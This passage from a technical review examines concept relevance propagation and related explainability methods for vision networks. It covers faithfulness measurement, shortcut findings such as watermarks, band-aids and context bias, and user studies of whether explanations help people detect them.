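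The experiment also compares the effects of components on the model's output, so it provides more evidence about nodes but little about edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* mentions a technique that could help with edges. The technique measures a few effects exactly, uses them to determine how the fast estimates tend to err, and corrects the remaining estimates. Someone who publishes a large composition tree could likewise ablate a sample of its edges and report how closely the tree's percentages match the measured effects.

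### Measuring what is missing

A tree could have the right channels and the right edges and still omit most of what activates its root. Adding up the relevance of the branches gives a first estimate of how much is missing, but that estimate consists of shares, with all their limitations. An ablation can measure it directly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use a formula for this that others developed for circuits in language models:

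$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(M)$ is the output of the full model. $\mathcal{L}(C)$ is the output with every component outside the circuit set to its average value, and $\mathcal{L}(\emptyset)$ is the output with all components set to their averages.

One could apply the formula to a composition tree by using the root's activation as $\mathcal{L}$. Suppose the root's activation on the photograph is 10 in the full network, 2 when every lower channel has its average value, and 6 when only the tree's channels keep their real values. The faithfulness is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, so the tree's channels restore half of the activation lost through averaging.

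A second measurement does the reverse, setting the tree's channels to their averages and keeping all the others. If the root still reaches 8, the remaining channels have a faithfulness of 0.75. This and the earlier 0.5 add up to more than 1, which can happen when two groups of channels can each activate the root on their own. A tree that showed only one group might restore most of the activation but omit an equally good alternative. The circuit literature therefore calls a circuit complete only if little of the behaviour remains without it.

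No one seems to have published these measurements for CRP trees either. The results would probably be low with two or three branches per channel, because relevance spreads widely in VGG-16. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, but only about 100 units from sparse autoencoders to reproduce most of it. A convolutional network that recognises birds may need fewer units, but a tree with three branches and two levels below the root has only 13 nodes.

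## What people have learned from concept-level explanations

Researchers made most of their discoveries with CRP by ranking the channels of one layer and looking at the reference examples, which does not require a tree. In the better studies, they also changed the image or the network to see whether the prediction depended on what they had found. The doubts about edges and missing branches do not affect these findings. Researchers have learned less from links between layers, and they have tested those findings less.

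### Watermarks

Some ImageNet photographs carry a watermark, such as faint white lettering across the middle. If watermarks are common in one class, a classifier can learn to treat lettering as evidence for that class. Researchers call such a shortcut a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

Achtibat and colleagues found such a feature in a photograph of a safe. The heatmap from VGG-16 with batch normalisation highlighted a horizontal band where the picture had a watermark. They ranked the channels of `features.30` by their relevance within this band, and the top channels included 203, 361 and 454. The RelMax examples for these channels showed written characters, as described earlier for channel 361.

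The researchers then set the 20 most relevant channels in the band to zero, one after another. These channels had supported the "safe" prediction, but the network still recognised the safe without them. This result comes from one photograph, so the lettering could still be decisive in a picture where the safe is harder to see.

The researchers also searched in reverse, from channel 361 to the classes in which it had the most relevance. They found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, and CRP heatmaps confirmed that the channel's relevance lay on the lettering. The lettering is faint enough to miss by eye, and examining only the safe class would have given no reason to check the others.

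The same search found that the channel also has legitimate uses, detecting the puma's whiskers mentioned earlier and the threads of spider webs. Suppose the channel adds 2 points to the score for "whistle" when it detects a watermark and 2 points to the score for "puma" when it detects whiskers. Deleting the channel would remove both contributions, so the network would become worse at recognising pumas. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting only the affected classes. Even that could do some damage, because the strands of a mop can also look like thin white lines, and the channel may respond to both the watermark and the mop in the same photograph.

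This analysis used the channels of a single layer. A composition tree could help with the repair if lettering and whiskers reach channel 361 through different channels of the layer below. A researcher could then weaken only the inputs for lettering, much as Hesse and colleagues split a channel by its inputs. Achtibat and colleagues did not try this.

The researchers found a more serious dependence in a photograph of a man standing in water, which VGG-16 classified as "swimming trunks". Of the five most relevant channels in `features.28`, three responded to his upper body, skin and hair, and two to the water. None seemed to respond to the trunks. When the researchers switched off the channels most relevant on the man's skin, the network's confidence fell quickly, which confirms that this prediction depended heavily on bare skin. A channel for trunks may well exist further down the ranking,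 since the top five account for only part of the score.

### Band-aids in pictures of skin lesions

The ISIC 2019 dataset contains photographs of skin lesions with their diagnoses. Many of the photographs include colourful band-aids, which have no medical significance. Achtibat and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on this dataset, and it classified 82% of the test images correctly.

In one photograph with a band-aid, the most relevant channel of `features.28` was channel 248, named "colorful band-aid". In the first layer, `features.0`, it was channel 12, named "yellow". The two layers were ranked separately, and no tree was built. The yellow channel plausibly contributes to the band-aid channel, but eleven convolutions lie between them, and no one measured how much of channel 248's relevance reached channel 12.

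To test whether band-aids affect the diagnosis, the researchers inserted one into 160 images that had none. They changed the activations inside the network instead of the pixels. Let $\mathbf{Z}_m$ be a layer's activations for an image without a band-aid and $\mathbf{Z}_p$ those for an image with one. The new activations are

$$\mathbf{Z}_m(\alpha) = \mathbf{Z}_m + \alpha\,\mathbf{M}\circ(\mathbf{Z}_p - \mathbf{Z}_m)$$

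The mask $\mathbf{M}$ is 1 at the positions that the band-aid covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The number α sets the strength of the change. If a channel's activation at a masked position is 2 without the band-aid and 10 with it, then α = 0.5 gives 6.

As α increased in `features.28`, the average score for melanocytic nevus, a benign mole, rose more than that of any other diagnosis. The score for class 0 fell the most, and this class is melanoma if the classes are numbered in the order the paper lists them. The predicted diagnosis changed for some images. A band-aid could therefore make the network more likely to classify a dangerous lesion next to it as harmless.

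In the second experiment, the researchers did the reverse for 25 images with band-aids, replacing the activations at the band-aid's positions with average activations for plain skin. This lowered the score for the benign mole and again sometimes changed the diagnosis. Inserting the band-aid in `features.0` or `features.10` instead of `features.28` also raised the score for the benign mole.

Inserting a band-aid and removing one changed the output in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the network uses band-aids. The two experiments do not show that channel 248 is responsible, because the mask selects positions and the researchers replaced all 512 channels there. Channels 506 and 331 also gained relevance after the insertion, and channels 506 and 152 lost relevance after the removal. Changing channel 248 alone would show how much of the effect depends on it.

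A later method, *S²COPE* (2026), finds a similar shortcut without examining channels. It uses a model that can describe images to propose concepts for ISIC photographs, in which coloured calibration patches tend to accompany benign lesions. Although it had no information about the patches, it produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". The researchers used these concepts to remove affected images from the training data and retrained the final classifier. They then inserted patches into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had diagnosed correctly. The patches caused errors in 74.9% of these images before the retraining and 59.9% after it, so much of the shortcut apparently remained.

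### Shirt collars

A heatmap can lead a person to suspect the wrong shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to classify faces as male or female. For one correctly classified woman, the heatmap showed negative relevance on her bright yellow collar. Two of the most relevant channels in `features.26` had reference examples of shirt collars, so the network had probably learned to associate this kind of clothing with men. From the heatmap alone, a viewer might have thought the network was responding to the colour.

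In another image, one of the male researchers wore a blond wig, and the network classified him as female. Channels for beards in `features.28` counted against this prediction, while channels for long hair and female-looking eyes counted for it. Both explanations used the channels of one layer, and neither was tested with an intervention. Changing the woman's collar, or only its colour, would test the first explanation.

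### Context bias in segmentation and detection

Segmentation networks assign each pixel to a class, and detection networks draw a box around each object. Heatmaps for these networks often look much like the predicted outline or box, so they add little to the prediction itself. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* adapts CRP to these networks by changing where the backward calculation starts. It starts from the class score of one box for detection, while for segmentation it starts from all the pixels that the network assigned to the class, each with a relevance of 1.

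To measure how much of each channel's contribution came from the background, Dreyer and colleagues defined a context score: the share of the channel's positive relevance that falls outside the box around the object, averaged over several images. Suppose a channel has a relevance of 8 inside the box and 2 outside it in one image, and 4 inside and 6 outside in another. The shares are 0.2 and 0.6, so the context score is 0.4.

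A channel's context score can differ greatly between classes. In the detection network YOLOv6, one channel for wavy textures responds to blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. The texture is part of the object for birds but part of the background for boats, so a single context score for the channel would hide this difference.

To check the scores, the researchers replaced the background with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. Relevance should change more in channels with high context scores. The correlation between score and change ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across four networks. Context scores based on activation had slightly lower correlations, from 0.50 to 0.71, but their typical error was more than twice as large (0.40 against 0.17). A giraffe channel responds to every giraffe in the picture, so when the explanation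 concerns only one of them, its response to the others is wrongly counted as background.

This check still measures relevance, so it does not show what happens to the prediction. Dreyer and colleagues tested that in two further experiments, after noticing that channels for dogs contributed to detections of frisbees. When they removed the dog from one photograph and filled in the gap, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. They also switched off the dog channels, which lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one.

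The average effect is small compared with the missed detection. A detector reports an object only if its score is high enough, so a small drop can make it miss a frisbee that it would otherwise barely detect. Filling in the gap may also have changed more than the dog channels.

Surfboards and people show how the training data can produce such a bias. In the training images, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off person channels lowered the score for surfboards more than switching off surfboard channels lowered the score for people. In some pictures, switching off three background channels made the network miss the surfboard. All of these channels came from single layers, and the researchers did not trace how the network composed them.

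### Findings that used several layers

The leopard tree described earlier is the clearest case of a CRP tree changing how a channel was interpreted. It showed that vegetation mattered more to the channel than the leopard's spots. Unlike the band-aid and frisbee findings, this one has no reported intervention to support it.

A second case is the electrocardiogram network, which Achtibat and colleagues trained on recordings from 47 people to sort heartbeats into five categories. They examined one premature ventricular contraction, an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and traced channels of `features.6` to channels of `features.0`. The network repeats a convolution, a ReLU and a pooling layer three times, so `features.6` is the third convolution and `features.0` is the first. The diagram leaves out the second convolution, and its lines combine all the routes through that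 layer.

The researchers report that channel 41 of `features.6` detects a high peak followed by a valley and is, on average, the most relevant channel for this category. The pattern matches how physicians describe such beats, which suggests that the network learned something medically sensible. But the channel accounted for only 4.4% of the absolute relevance. The diagram's caption describes channel 41 differently, as "low, rising signal", so what the channel detects is less certain than the text alone suggests.

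The more recent *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* uses links between concepts to search for shortcuts automatically. It builds one graph of concepts for a whole vision transformer. For a chosen class, a program finds the concept that most influences the class score. It then combines the links into this concept with counts of how often other concepts are active in the same images. A concept that is strongly linked to the most influential concept and often active with it, but does not belong to the object, may reflect a spurious correlation. The study gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in the transformer ViT-B/16.

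The search needs no human labels, so it is practical for a thousand classes. A person still has to decide whether a linked concept is spurious, since flowers near a hummingbird and the bird's own beak could both have strong links. They could then test whether the prediction depends on the suspected object by removing it from the picture, as Dreyer and colleagues did with the dog.

### The black-border study

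In these cases, researchers interpreted their own explanations. Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether other people could use CRP to detect a shortcut. They trained two VGG-16 networks with images that had a thick black border. For the first network, only images from 30 classes had the border, and the network learned to use it. For the second, images from all classes had it, so the border did not help to tell the classes apart.

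Cropping the border out of the test images confirmed the difference. It lowered the first network's class score by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%. The researchers therefore knew the right answer for every image, which is rare in studies of explanations.

They recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each participant saw explanations for 14 images, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Participants also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. One of the methods, Grad-CAM, makes a coarse heatmap from the activations and gradients of a late layer.

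| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax examples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Participants who saw integrated gradients learned almost nothing about the border, since their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet they were the most confident group. CRP led to significantly higher accuracy than every other method but received the lowest rating for clarity. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed some participants.

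Participants using CRP were better at detecting the shortcut than at ruling it out. They recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered, but also thought it mattered in 27.4% of the cases in which it did not. With Grad-CAM, this false alarm rate was 47.4%.

Participants in the CRP group saw the four most relevant channels of `features.28`, each with a heatmap, a masked copy of the image, reference examples and a suggested label. They saw no lower-layer channels and no lines between channels, so the study did not test composition trees.

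The labels also make it hard to say why CRP did better. The researchers, who knew what the study was about, had edited MILAN's suggested labels where necessary. The other groups had only heatmaps. A label that mentioned a border or a frame could have let participants answer without studying the pictures. A group with reference examples but no labels would have shown how much the wording helped. Participants also knew in advance which shortcut to look for, whereas someone checking a new network usually does not.

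### Later user studies

A harder test is to ask people to predict how a network will classify a new image. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang et al., 2025) used this test with 465 participants. Its method selects the smallest set of last-layer features that reproduces the network's prediction, then blurs parts of the image to find a region that each feature depends on. Participants studied images with the network's answers and one type of explanation, then predicted its answers for new images without explanations.

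The researchers divided each group's average accuracy by that of a group that saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. They compared their method with ordinary heatmaps and with ACE and CRAFT, two methods that find concepts automatically.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heatmap | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
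| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic helped most in the first task, which involved a biased network. In the third task, which concerned the network's mistakes, none of the explanations did better than giving people no explanation. This comparison shows why it is useful to include a group without explanations, which the black-border study lacked. People can learn a good deal from a network's answers alone, and an explanation can distract them. VisionLogic does not connect features across layers, and its study did not include CRP.

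Several other studies asked about concepts one at a time. *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses about how interpretable people found concepts from early and late layers of a network. *ConEx* (2026) asked participants to describe each concept they recognised in one or two words, and measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The same measurement would be useful for a composition tree, because a node's name means little if other people would choose a different one.

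*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closer to studying composition. Its 73 participants saw groups of images that represented either a concept or one of its sub-concepts, and had to find the image that did not belong. In a second task, they chose between concepts and sub-concepts. Finding the odd image shows whether a group has a recognisable theme, but not whether the sub-concept contributes to the concept above it. People could recognise wheels even if the network did not use them to detect cars.

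In two studies, people did evaluate connections. Most of the 33 participants in the study by Kwon and colleagues, described earlier, found the connections appropriate. Ding and colleagues had six people check the meanings given to the units in their transformer circuits and the relations between those units. These judgments show whether the connections make sense to people, but a network can also rely on a connection that seems strange, such as the one from dogs to frisbees.

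No published user study appears to have tested whether a composition tree helps people predict a network's behaviour. One could adapt the black-border study by showing one group the four channels and another the same channels plus their most relevant inputs. If a channel responded to dark areas in general, its inputs might show whether the border or a dark object had activated it. The second group should then raise fewer false alarms.

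The extra information would take time to read. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, naming two units and predicting their responses took participants 25 minutes on average. At that rate, a tree with 13 nodes would take more than two and a half hours. Such a study would probably have to use very small trees or supply the names, which would raise the same problem as the labels in the black-border study.
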